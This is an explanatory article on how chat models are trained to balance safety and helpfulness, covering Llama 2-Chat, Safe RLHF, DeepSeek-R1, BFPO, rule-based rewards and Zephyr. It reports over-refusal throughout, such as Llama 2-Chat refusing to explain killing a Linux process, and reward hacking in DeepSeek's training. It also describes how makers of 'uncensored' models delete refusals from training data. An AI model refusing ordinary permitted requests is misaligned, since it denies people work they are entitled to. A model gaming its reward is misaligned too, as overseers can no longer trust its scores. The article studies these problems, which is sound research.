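Choosing the higher-scoring of two answers also raises the average score, even without a safety instruction. If scores were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average would rise from 0.5 to about 0.67. A fair test of the instruction would compare an answer generated with it to a second answer sampled without it, and Touvron and colleagues don't report that comparison.

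A more serious weakness is that the safety score barely reflects whether an answer is useful. In one of Meta's examples, the prompt casts the model as a woman with strong opinions about pizza and invites her out for a slice. One version of the model accepts and scores 0.44 for safety and 0.81 for helpfulness. Another declines because discussing pizza would be unprofessional, and scores 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness. The selection step would have chosen the refusal. Only the adversarial-prompt rule protects against this error, and like the combination rule, it depends on correct labels.

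### The default system prompt

A developer can also leave the safety instruction in place while people use the model, usually in a system prompt, which is text the software puts before the conversation. Llama 2-Chat's code came with a default system prompt. It contained an instruction to be helpful "while being safe", a list of kinds of content to avoid, and a request for responses that were "socially unbiased and positive in nature". Meta also used that request, almost word for word, in one of its distillation instructions during training.

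Meta could limit safety context distillation to adversarial prompts and discard bad answers before training. A default system prompt, by contrast, applies to every conversation, including harmless ones, and nobody checks the answers before users see them.

Meta later recommended removing the system prompt from the defaults to reduce false refusals, according to a copy of its update notes on the code-sharing platform OpenI. The notes identify overly broad instructions to be cautious as one possible cause. Meta's code change kept the prompt as an example for people who wanted to experiment, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes the system prompt as optional. Meta could remove the prompt by deleting a few lines of text, but undoing distillation would have required more training.

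That also makes distillation more durable when a developer releases the weights, because what the model learned in training remains even if a user leaves out the system prompt. Further training can still weaken this learned behavior.

Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, measured the prompt's effect on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat. Without the prompt, the model already refused nearly all of 400 direct harmful requests. Adding it reduced the share of very harmful answers from 2.75% to zero, a difference of 11 answers. It also reduced the model's score on grade-school maths problems by about two-thirds, from 20.32% to 6.52%.

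The results were different after Lyu and colleagues trained the model further on maths. Without the safety prompt in training or in use, the share of very harmful answers rose to 11%. Adding the prompt only in use reduced the share to 1.08%, but including it in both training and use raised it to 18.08%. They therefore recommend fine-tuning without the safety prompt and adding it afterwards.

*How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024) tested models on stereotypes and found that adding a safety prompt at run time increased refusals most for Llama 2 and reduced them for the Mistral and Qwen models. Llama 2-Chat's safety training may have made it especially responsive to such prompts, though the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

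### Distilling an instruction into newer models

*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) applied a closely related method to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It added an instruction before each harmful prompt saying that the prompt was harmful and that the model should refuse. The model answered harmless prompts without an instruction. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, removed answers it classified as unsafe, and the model trained on the rest. The classifier assessed each answer on its own, whereas Meta's rule required only that an answer improve on the original.

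For Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, they compared this with training on answers from other sources. HarmBench and WildJailbreak are sets of harmful requests, and the XSTest column covers only XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Training answers | HarmBench, unsafe answers | WildJailbreak, unsafe answers | XSTest, false refusals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 35.05% | 38.35% | 0.40% |
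| The model's own, under the instruction | 9.14% | 7.35% | 1.20% |
| A larger model's, guided by safety policies | 24.42% | 29.25% | 6.80% |
| Refusals with a fixed line of reasoning | 24.42% | 28.05% | 37.60% |

Training on the model's own answers gave the best balance here, and the model's average score on four reasoning tests rose from 76.08% to 78.42%. The training sets differed in more than who wrote the answers, so the table can't show that self-written answers caused the whole advantage. For the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, training on the larger model's answers led to fewer unsafe responses on HarmBench than training on its own (21.26% against 27.08%), but more false refusals on XSTest (12.00% against 1.60%). Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training data and judged the harmful-request tests, so training may have exploited its mistakes.

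Lee and colleagues also tried leaving out the instruction. Without it, the average error rate on their four safety tests was 21.3%, compared with 19.6% for the original model and 4.5% with the instruction. But this version trained only on prompts for which all five of the model's sampled answers were safe. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time would pass only about 3% of the time, so the training prompts were mostly ones the model already handled well. The instruction's advantage would probably be smaller against a version that kept any safe answer.

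The method requires a model that can already recognise harm when told to look for it, and Lee and colleagues warn that a base model without safety training may not be able to. Meta's training order suits this requirement because SFT on safe demonstrations came before distillation.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues found in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) that limiting the instruction to harmful prompts doesn't by itself prevent false refusals. They wanted Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. A single attempt with the instruction failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 19.88% of the harmful prompts. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced that to 0.20%.

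They then trained the model on these refusals alone. Its average rate of unsafe answers on three general tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But its false refusal rate on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%, even though every refusal in the training data answered a harmful prompt. Llama 2-Chat's large amount of helpfulness data may therefore have mattered as much as Meta's two safeguards.

Adding harmless examples to the training data reduced false refusals. In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues replaced another model's answers to harmless prompts with Qwen3-8B's own, and false refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. They also trained on pairs of similar political prompts, one harmful and one harmless. On new pairs, refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%.

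## Is a separate safety reward model better than a single signal?

The published evidence for labelling safety separately is stronger than the evidence for training a separate safety reward model. Annotators agree more often when they judge safety and helpfulness one at a time. But a team can use those separate labels either in a single training loss or to train a second reward model, and the few comparisons of these two approaches also vary many other things.

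### Three combination rules

Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol is dangerous, and the chat model writes two answers. The first refuses, and the second gives the safe limit and the signs of an overdose. Let $R$ be an answer's helpfulness score and $C$ its cost, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for safe ones. The invented scores are $R=-1$ and $C=-4$ for the refusal, and $R=3$ and $C=-1$ for the second answer. Both answers are safe, but the refusal's cost is further below zero.

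A weighted sum scores each answer as $R - \nu C$, where the team fixes the weight $\nu$ before training.

A constraint instead limits the average cost:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le c.$$

The team trains under this limit by scoring each answer as $R - \lambda C$. The weight $\lambda$, a Lagrange multiplier, rises during training while the average cost is above $c$ and falls while the average cost is below $c$.

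Routing uses only one of the two scores for each prompt:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} -C & \text{if the prompt belongs to the safety set},\\ R & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Llama 2-Chat's rule is routing with a 0.15 safety threshold added for untagged prompts.

| Rule | Refusal | Frank answer | Higher score |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Weighted sum, $\nu = 1$ | 3 | 4 | Frank answer |
| Weighted sum, $\nu = 2$ | 7 | 5 | Refusal |
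| Constraint, $\lambda = 1$ | 3 | 4 | Frank answer |
| Constraint, $\lambda = 1.44$ | 4.76 | 4.44 | Refusal |
| Routing, prompt in safety set | 4 | 1 | Refusal |
| Routing, prompt in helpfulness set | −1 | 3 | Frank answer |

With a fixed weight, the frank answer scores higher than the refusal as long as $\nu$ is below 4/3. Under the constraint, the ranking of these two answers also depends on how the model answers other prompts. If too many of those answers are harmful, $\lambda$ rises and the refusal scores higher. Training therefore also pushes a model that gives harmful answers to requests for bomb-making instructions towards refusing questions about medicine. Routing avoids this, but the ranking then depends on which set the prompt is in.

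### Safe RLHF: a weight that adjusts itself

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University applied the constraint rule to a chat model. They started from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's first LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instruction examples.

Crowdworkers first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the answers to each prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they never had to decide which mattered more. For the question "How to become a serial killer", a complete and well-organised answer ranks higher for helpfulness, while a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

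Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings with the standard loss. They trained a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(x,y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here $y_1$ is the more harmful answer of the pair, and each $s$ is $+1$ if workers labelled that answer harmful and $-1$ if they labelled it safe. The first term is the usual ranking loss. The other two push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Dai and colleagues interpret these two terms as comparing each answer with an imaginary answer on the boundary between safe and unsafe, which has a cost of zero.

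The constraint needs this zero point, just as Llama 2-Chat's threshold needed scores with a fixed reference point.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. RL can't easily enforce that, so they limited the average cost instead, to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. With a limit on the average, very safe answers can make up for a harmful one. For example, nine answers at −4 and one at +6 average −3.

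After each step, the multiplier changes according to

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\bar{C}_k - c),$$

where $\bar{C}_k$ is a moving average of recent costs and $\alpha$ sets the speed. With $\alpha = 0.04$, as in the last two rounds, and an average cost 2 points above the limit, four updates take $\lambda$ from 1 to 1.44. That is enough to reverse the ranking in the paracetamol example.

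In each round, the team collected new answers from the latest model, had workers label them, trained new reward and cost models, and ran PPO. By the second round, the model handled most of the original safety prompts, so the team attacked it before the second and third rounds and added the prompts that exposed weaknesses. The cost model's accuracy at telling safe answers from unsafe ones fell from 95.62% in the first round to 84.54% in the second, perhaps because the new prompts produced harder cases.

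The share of harmful answers on the team's evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% after the third round. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, it would win about 89% and 80% of those comparisons. Alpaca-7B was an easy model to improve on. Many of the evaluation prompts were also about harmful topics, so these results are weak evidence about false refusals.

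### What the Safe RLHF comparisons show

The most relevant comparison reused the first-round answers, but workers gave one overall preference per pair. Workers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time on the overall preference, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. The chat model trained on the overall preferences became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues report these results only in a chart of win rates judged by GPT-4.

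Both runs used the same base model and answers, but Safe RLHF had two rankings and a set of safety labels, while the other run had one ranking. Safe RLHF also used more compute because it trained and ran an extra 7-billion-parameter model. The result supports the combination of separate labels, a second model and an adjustable weight, but doesn't show which of these produced it.

In a second comparison, Dai and colleagues kept both models but replaced the multiplier with a fixed weight. They tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved results on one aim at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than Safe RLHF.

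This probably makes fixed weights look worse than they are. In the idealised problem with a KL penalty, the best model under the constraint is also the best model for a weighted sum with $\nu$ set to the multiplier's final value. The multiplier's main advantage would then be that it finds a good weight in one run. A finer search around 1 and 2 might have closed the gap.

Dai and colleagues also tried using the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost. This improved harmlessness far less than the full cost model did, which suggests that the cost model learned something from the rankings that the safe and unsafe labels alone did not provide.

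Later work has focused on guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to satisfy its constraint. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves convergence for two related algorithms that don't use a fitted reward model. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every version of the model that runs during training to satisfy the constraints. But if a constraint applies to an average, a model guaranteed to satisfy it can still occasionally give a very harmful answer.

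### DeepSeek-R1: each query gets one reward model

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used routing for the reasoning model it released in January 2025. That model writes out its reasoning and then a summary for the user. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reward models that differ in both their inputs and their training.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs. DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model, judged each pair four times with the answers in random order. DeepSeek averaged the four judgements, kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, and kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length overall. This reward model reads only the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning.

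The safety model was trained on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. It scores each answer individually, and the score covers the reasoning as well as the summary. Scoring the reasoning makes sense for an open model because users can see it, and a refusal is little use if the reasoning above it contains harmful instructions.

Each general query belongs to either the safety or the helpfulness dataset, and the matching reward model provides its preference score. Unlike Llama 2-Chat's rule, this rule has no threshold to catch unsafe answers to queries in the helpfulness set. Answers to queries in the safety set get no reward for being helpful.

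Training on safe and unsafe labels should at least make the safety model less eager to reward refusals. If it were certain that both answers about paracetamol were safe, it would score them almost equally. But DeepSeek's RL algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), weakens this advantage. It samples a group of answers to each query and turns each reward $r_i$ into

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

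Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation removes their scale. A group with safety scores between 0.97 and 0.99 can therefore change the model as much as a group with scores between 0.1 and 0.9, unless the rewards for format and language vary more. Training could still strongly reinforce a refusal that scores only slightly safer than a good answer.

DeepSeek used preference rewards from the two reward models only in the last 400 of the final RL stage's 1,700 steps. It found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which the chat model raises its score without giving better answers. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek used rules that check the result, which are harder to exploit.

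The model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 62.1 to 87.6 over that final stage. The stage-by-stage results include no safety test, so they don't show how much the safety model contributed.

In a supplement, DeepSeek compares the finished R1 model with other leading models on six public safety tests. It concludes that R1's own safety is moderate, about the same as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. R1 did about as well as the other models on most tests but much worse on HarmBench. DeepSeek attributes the low HarmBench score to R1's failure to refuse copyright requests, such as a prompt for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". If so, the score reflects harm that many users would consider minor.

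The comparison with other companies' models isn't entirely even, because their scores include any external filters and DeepSeek counted requests blocked by a filter as safe. DeepSeek's own service also has a filter that checks messages against a keyword list and sends suspicious conversations to DeepSeek-V3 for review under 11 written standards. DeepSeek rates R1's safety as superior with this filter in place, but people who download the weights have to build their own.

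### Putting both aims into one loss

Reward models cost money to train and run, and a chat model can learn to exploit their errors. For Llama 3, Meta avoided a separate safety score by putting safety pairs into DPO with the rest of its preference data. The drawback is that an ordinary preference pair doesn't record whether an answer was chosen because it was safer or more useful.

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, kept that information without training any reward models. Their method, BFPO, needs a helpfulness ranking for each pair and a safe or unsafe label for each answer. It combines them into a target

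$$g = \tfrac{3}{2}s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}s_2 - \alpha,$$

where $s_1$ is 1 if the more helpful answer is safe and 0 if it isn't, and $s_2$ is the same for the less helpful answer. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the possible targets are:

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target |
|---|---|---:|
| Safe | Unsafe | 1 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

The loss is

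$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_1|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}{\pi(y_2|x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \frac{g}{\tau}\right)^2,$$

where $y_1$ is the more helpful answer and $\tau$ is a constant. The logarithm is the same comparison of probabilities that DPO uses. A positive target makes the more helpful answer more likely relative to the other one, and a negative target makes it less likely. When both answers are unsafe, the method favours the less helpful one, which is sensible because vague instructions for a crime do less damage than good ones.

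In the paracetamol example, both answers are safe, so the target is 0.5 and training favours the frank one. The refusal's extra margin of safety doesn't affect the target. But if a labeller marked the frank answer unsafe, the target would become −1, so a single label can reverse the training signal, as it can under routing.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this loss has the same optimum as RL with a reward that multiplies a safety term by a helpfulness term. The proof assumes that the pairs come from the model being trained. Their experiments use existing public datasets, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to those experiments.

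They also argue that multiplying the scores approximates a threshold rule like Llama 2-Chat's, but the two methods can rank answers very differently. On an untagged prompt, Llama 2-Chat's rule ranks an answer with scores of 0.16 for safety and 0.90 for helpfulness above one with 0.99 and 0.85. Multiplying the scores reverses that ranking, with products of 0.14 and 0.84.

### How BFPO compares with DPO and RL

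Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open base model, on 30,000 helpfulness examples and 30,000 safety examples from the Safe RLHF project. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's. The last column shows the share of answers that were harmless on tests meant to draw out harmful text.

| Method | Preference data | AlpacaEval | Harmless answers |
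|---|---|---:|---:|
| DPO | Helpfulness only | 10.99% | 62.94% |
| DPO | Safety only | 4.34% | 96.91% |
| DPO | Both | 14.71% | 39.71% |
| IPO | Both | 13.15% | 89.76% |
| RL with a public reward model | Both | 10.83% | 64.88% |
| BFPO | Both | 13.33% | 95.24% |

Plain DPO on the mixed data produced a less safe model than DPO on helpfulness data alone, so adding safety pairs to a single signal can reduce safety. But IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, did much better on the same mixture without keeping separate labels, so the form of the loss explains much of BFPO's advantage over DPO.

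BFPO's smaller lead over IPO may come largely from how it samples data. It draws equal batches from the safety and helpfulness sets, while the other methods used a simple mixture. With $\alpha$ set to zero, 92.87% of BFPO's answers were harmless with balanced batches and 88.76% without them, which is slightly below IPO's rate.

A second experiment is more favourable to BFPO. Zhang and colleagues took the model from the first row of the table and trained it further with BFPO, DPO and IPO separately, each time using the same 1,500 prompts that had drawn harmful answers from it. The share of harmless answers rose to 88.79% with BFPO, 74.39% with DPO and 72.82% with IPO, with no loss of helpfulness.

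The RL result is weak evidence against separate safety reward models. Zhang and colleagues scored both helpfulness and safety with one off-the-shelf reward model, and they suspected that its scores didn't distinguish good answers from bad ones clearly enough. They didn't train a safety model on BFPO's safety data, so the comparison doesn't test the approach used in Llama 2-Chat and Safe RLHF.

Zhang and colleagues also compared BFPO with the finished Llama 2-Chat and Safe RLHF models. BFPO had the highest average safety score, at 77.16%, compared with 73.80% for Llama 2-Chat and 71.80% for Safe RLHF. But half of that average comes from tests of whether a model recognises bias, toxicity and ethical problems, and BFPO's lead over Llama 2-Chat comes entirely from that half. On the tests of harmful text, 96.21% of Llama 2-Chat's answers were harmless, compared with 95.24% for BFPO and 91.23%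 for Safe RLHF. The three models started from different base models and used very different amounts of data and compute, so these figures can't show which training method is better. The researchers also didn't test for false refusals on borderline prompts.

BFPO shows that training with a single loss can take little compute, as its preference stage took about six hours on four GPUs. It still requires choosing a balance between safety and helpfulness. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 increased harmless answers from 87.39% to 96.66% but cut the AlpacaEval score from 13.61% to 7.21%.

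### Replacing fixed safety labels with written rules

All these methods rely on labels that reflect the safety policy at the time of labeling, so the team has to relabel its data if the policy changes. Labels can also carry the annotators' own assumptions. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, report that some annotators at OpenAI preferred answers about self-harm that gave a US hotline number, which would not help people elsewhere.

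Their alternative is to write the policy as small statements that a language model can check, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response criticises the user". The reward becomes

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $R_{\text{help}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each $\phi_i$ is mostly the grader's estimate of the probability that one statement is true, and $w_i$ is its weight. Which statements count depends on whether the policy calls for a brief refusal, a gentler refusal or a full answer.

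To set the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four answers of different quality for each of about 6,700 safety-related prompts. They then adjusted the weights so that, where possible, the total reward ranked better answers at least 1 point above worse ones. This puts the rules and the helpfulness score on a common scale, which Llama 2-Chat's two scores lacked. Fitting the weights takes a few minutes on a laptop. Researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand to tune the grader's instructions.

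OpenAI compared this with a single reward model trained on helpfulness data plus human safety comparisons for the same prompts. The team took 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

| Training | Unsafe answers, human evaluation | False refusals, human evaluation | Unsafe answers, WildChat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Helpfulness data only | 6.36% | 1.87% | 30.66% |
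| Human safety labels, one reward model | 0.00% | 15.30% | 0.18% |
| Helpfulness model plus rules | 2.73% | 2.99% | 3.97% |

The model trained with rules made about four-fifths fewer false refusals than the one trained on human labels, but it gave more unsafe answers. That increase looks small in the first column because only 70 of the 353 prompts in the human evaluation called for a refusal. On WildChat, the model trained with rules gave roughly 20 times as many unsafe answers as the other model. Mu and colleagues prefer the rules based on a score that averages success at avoiding unsafe answers and success at avoiding false refusals, but a developer worried mainly about harmful answers could reasonably choose the human labels.

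The two runs used the same safety prompts and model size, but their labels came from different sources and their SFT examples also differed. In the first run with the human data, the chat model refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation because the comparisons contained too few examples of refusals ranked low. The team fixed the data before the comparison in the table. A single reward model can evidently work, but it depends on annotators happening to produce the right contrasts, whereas the rule-based method generates them by design.

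Mu and colleagues also scored safety prompts by the rules alone, without the helpfulness score, which is effectively DeepSeek-R1's routing. False refusals rose slightly. This is a rare direct comparison of routing with summing the two scores, and it suggests that some credit for helpfulness is useful even on sensitive prompts.

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that takes a written list of safety rules as input, along with the conversation and the answer. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Meta developed this Configurable Safety Reward Model from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. It is trained on the same conversation under a stricter and a more lenient version of a rule to distinguish between the two. To change the policy, a team edits the rules and reruns RL, without new labels or a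 new reward model.

The reward model doesn't follow the policy text perfectly. It rated 84.3% of answers that broke a given rule as unsafe. Deleting the rule lowered that rate by only 12.5 percentage points, while replacing it with a rule that allowed the content lowered it by 70.8 points. The model still applies some of its old standards when a policy doesn't cover something, so a team has to state what it wants to permit.

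Jiang and colleagues multiplied this safety score by a helpfulness score and used the product to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with RL for five settings, including film production and language learning. As a baseline, they used the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B model as the safety scorer. Averaged over the five settings, training with the configurable model gave higher helpfulness than the baseline (4.80 versus 3.61) but lower safety (0.81 versus 0.90). The combined score was higher and the safety score lower in every setting. Jiang and colleagues considered the baseline overly cautious, which is plausible given its low helpfulness. They did not study whether a chat model could learn to satisfy the wording of a policy while breaking its intent.

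## What happened when recipes left safety data out?

In October 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released Zephyr-7B, a chat model trained without a safety reward model or any data added to teach refusals. It scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat on a popular chat test, but it also wrote a scam text message when asked. Other developers left safety data out in different ways. The French company Mistral AI offered safety as an optional system prompt, and some developers searched their training data for refusals and deleted them.

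### Zephyr's two datasets

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) trained the base model Mistral 7B using SFT on a dataset called UltraChat, then DPO on one called UltraFeedback. Other language models had written and rated all the answers, so the recipe needed no human annotators. A typical training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

UltraChat contains 1.47 million dialogues generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team first trained on all of them, but the resulting model made capitalisation mistakes and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when a user asked how to clean a car. It then corrected the capitalisation and filtered the dialogues to favour helpfulness and remove the unwanted responses. About 200,000 dialogues remained, or 14% of the original set.

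Hugging Face's model card for *zephyr-7b-beta* describes this kind of filtering as removing the datasets' "in-built alignment". According to the card, this made the model more helpful but also likely to produce problematic text when prompted to. The phrase probably refers to cautious habits in the original answers, such as disclaimers and perhaps refusals. If so, Zephyr's developers added no safety data and also removed some of the caution already in the general data. Tunstall and colleagues don't report how many of the deleted dialogues contained refusals.

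### How helpfulness ratings can reward a harmful answer

The preference pairs came from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets. About 20,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and many of the rest were academic language tasks. For each prompt, four models drawn at random from a pool of 17 each wrote an answer. The pool included GPT-4 and the three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, so some of the answers were probably refusals.

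GPT-4 then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The instruction-following scale runs from 1 ("Irrelevant") to 5 ("Comprehensive Compliance") and has no exception for harmful instructions.

Tunstall and colleagues averaged each answer's ratings, marked the answer with the highest average as chosen, and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. Here are invented ratings for four answers to a request for a scam text message.

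| Answer | Instruction-following | Helpfulness | Truthfulness | Honesty | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Convincing scam message | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.50 |
| Scam message with a disclaimer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| Clumsy scam message | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.50 |
| Refusal | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3.25 |

The convincing scam message becomes the chosen answer. The refusal has a one-in-three chance of becoming the rejected answer, in which case DPO directly trains the model to prefer the scam to the refusal. Otherwise the pair contains two scam messages, and DPO trains the model to prefer the more convincing one.

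GPT-4 might not have applied the scale so literally. Its own safety training may have led it to give harmful answers low ratings despite the instructions. Neither team reports how often a harmful answer scored higher than a refusal, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Tunstall and colleagues publish two examples that suggest the problem began before DPO. After SFT alone, the model wrote a scam text message when asked. After DPO, it wrote another and added a note calling the message fake and educational. When a user asked for a roast, the SFT model insulted the user's taste in music and cooking, while the DPO model offered "constructive criticism". In these examples, DPO on helpfulness ratings made the model more polite but didn't teach it to refuse. Tunstall and colleagues thought that adding examples of adversarial prompts to the DPO stage would probably make the model safer.

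Cui and colleagues deliberately added no safety conversations to UltraFeedback, and they warn that models trained on it could therefore still behave unethically under adversarial prompts. Tunstall and colleagues state that they focused on helpfulness and didn't consider whether their model produces harmful outputs or illegal advice. They say they left safety out because relying on the outputs of publicly available models made good safety data harder to produce.

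That reason is only partly convincing, because Anthropic had already published the harmlessness comparisons that Meta used for its safety reward model. The answers came from older models and may not have been good enough to imitate, but the prompts were usable. Hugging Face itself turned those prompts into new safety data about three months later.

### What Zephyr gained

MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to rate, from 1 to 10, a model's answers to two-turn questions. AlpacaEval here used GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

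| Chat model | Base model | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Zephyr-7B | Mistral 7B | 7.34 | 90.60% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Mistral 7B | 6.84 | not reported |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Llama 2 70B | 6.86 | 92.66% |

Zephyr's MT-Bench score was impressive for a model a tenth the size of Llama 2-Chat 70B, but its AlpacaEval score was slightly lower than the larger model's. Zephyr also had a different base model, Mistral 7B. Mistral 7B Instruct almost matched Llama 2-Chat 70B on MT-Bench after simple fine-tuning on public data, so much of Zephyr's result probably comes from its base model.

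Preference training also helped. In a comparison of shorter runs, one pass of DPO raised the MT-Bench score from the 6.64 reached with SFT to 7.00. A second round of SFT on UltraFeedback's best-rated answers reduced the score to 6.19, so the gain came from comparing good answers with worse ones. But GPT-4 both rated the training answers and judged the test, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 favours models trained on its outputs.

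None of these comparisons tests the same recipe with and without safety data, so they can't show that leaving it out improved the model. The closest evidence is the model card's statement, given without figures, that removing built-in alignment raised the MT-Bench score. The card lists an earlier version, Zephyr-7B-α, at 6.88, but doesn't attribute the later gain to any one change.

### Mistral's optional safety prompt

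Mistral AI released a chat model, Mistral 7B Instruct, shortly before Zephyr. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023), in *Mistral 7B*, call it a "simple and preliminary demonstration" that the base model is easy to fine-tune. They trained it on public instruction datasets and left safety to a system prompt that developers could add. The prompt begins "Always assist with care, respect, and truth" and instructs the model to avoid harmful, unethical or prejudiced content.

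With Mistral's system prompt, the model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in Mistral's test. Jiang and colleagues don't report how many it declined without the system prompt, so the result doesn't show how much the system prompt contributed. They do report that helpfulness, as measured by MT-Bench, fell from 6.84 with no system prompt to 6.58 with Mistral's and 6.38 with the longer one written for Llama 2-Chat.

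"Mistral 7B" compares how Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2-Chat 13B responded when asked how to kill a Linux process, each with its own company's safety prompt. Mistral's model explained the command, while Llama 2-Chat refused on the grounds that terminating processes is unethical. Both models answered correctly without a safety prompt. The false refusal therefore came from Llama 2-Chat's training combined with its prompt, and removing the prompt fixed it.

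Mistral proposed a second safeguard, in which the model classifies a prompt or an answer as acceptable or harmful. On a balanced set of ordinary and adversarial prompts, it correctly labelled 95.6% of the acceptable ones, and 99.4% of the prompts it labelled acceptable were acceptable. With 100 prompts of each kind, a filter based on these labels would wrongly block about 4 ordinary prompts and let through fewer than 1 adversarial prompt. These results are good, but Mistral selected the test prompts itself.

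A company can use Mistral's safety prompt in a public chatbot and leave it out of a tool for security researchers, but a developer who has never heard of the prompt will also leave it out. Lyu and colleagues point out that teams may deploy models with a safety prompt that was absent from the training data, and say they knew of no detailed study of this practice.

### Deleting refusals from the data

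Makers of "uncensored" models go further than Zephyr's team. They typically take a dataset of answers written by ChatGPT, search it for phrases such as "as an AI language model" or "I cannot", and delete the matching conversations. They then fine-tune a base model on the rest, which contains few or no refusals.

Such a search can miss refusals that are worded unusually, and it can delete useful answers in which the model admits that it can't open a link or doesn't know something. A model trained on the remaining data may be more likely to make things up.

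Eric Hartford, who released uncensored versions of several open models in 2023, made the best-known case for such models in a blog post that year. He argued that ChatGPT's refusals reflect one culture's values and obstruct legitimate work, such as writing a novel with evil characters. He also believed that people should control the software on their own computers, and that developers who want a model with particular values need to start from one without built-in values.

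Some safety researchers also want to start with a chat model that has had no safety training. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) calls for a helpful chat model, "preferably with no alignment baked in", for an experiment in adding safety training. A team studying refusals can measure the effect of its own data more cleanly if the model hasn't already learned to refuse.

The argument about personal control is weaker, because a model's answers affect others besides the person running it. Hugging Face found that Mistral 7B Instruct could help someone build a personalised scam system, and the people targeted would have no say in how the model was set up. Hugging Face also gives the example of an AI tutor for children, whose developer would need safeguards. The tutor would have none if that developer started from an uncensored model and didn't add any.

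Hartford's complaint about fiction is valid, but deleting every refusal is a crude way to address it. A team could instead train on pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, as López-Ávila and colleagues did for political prompts. That approach takes more work, and few hobbyists in 2023 had suitable data.

Lyu and colleagues cite several studies in which people deliberately fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to break their safety training. Defenders of uncensored models can use such results to argue that safety training in open weights is easy to remove anyway. This is a good reason not to rely on refusals against a determined attacker who has the weights, but it matters less for ordinary users, most of whom never fine-tune a model.

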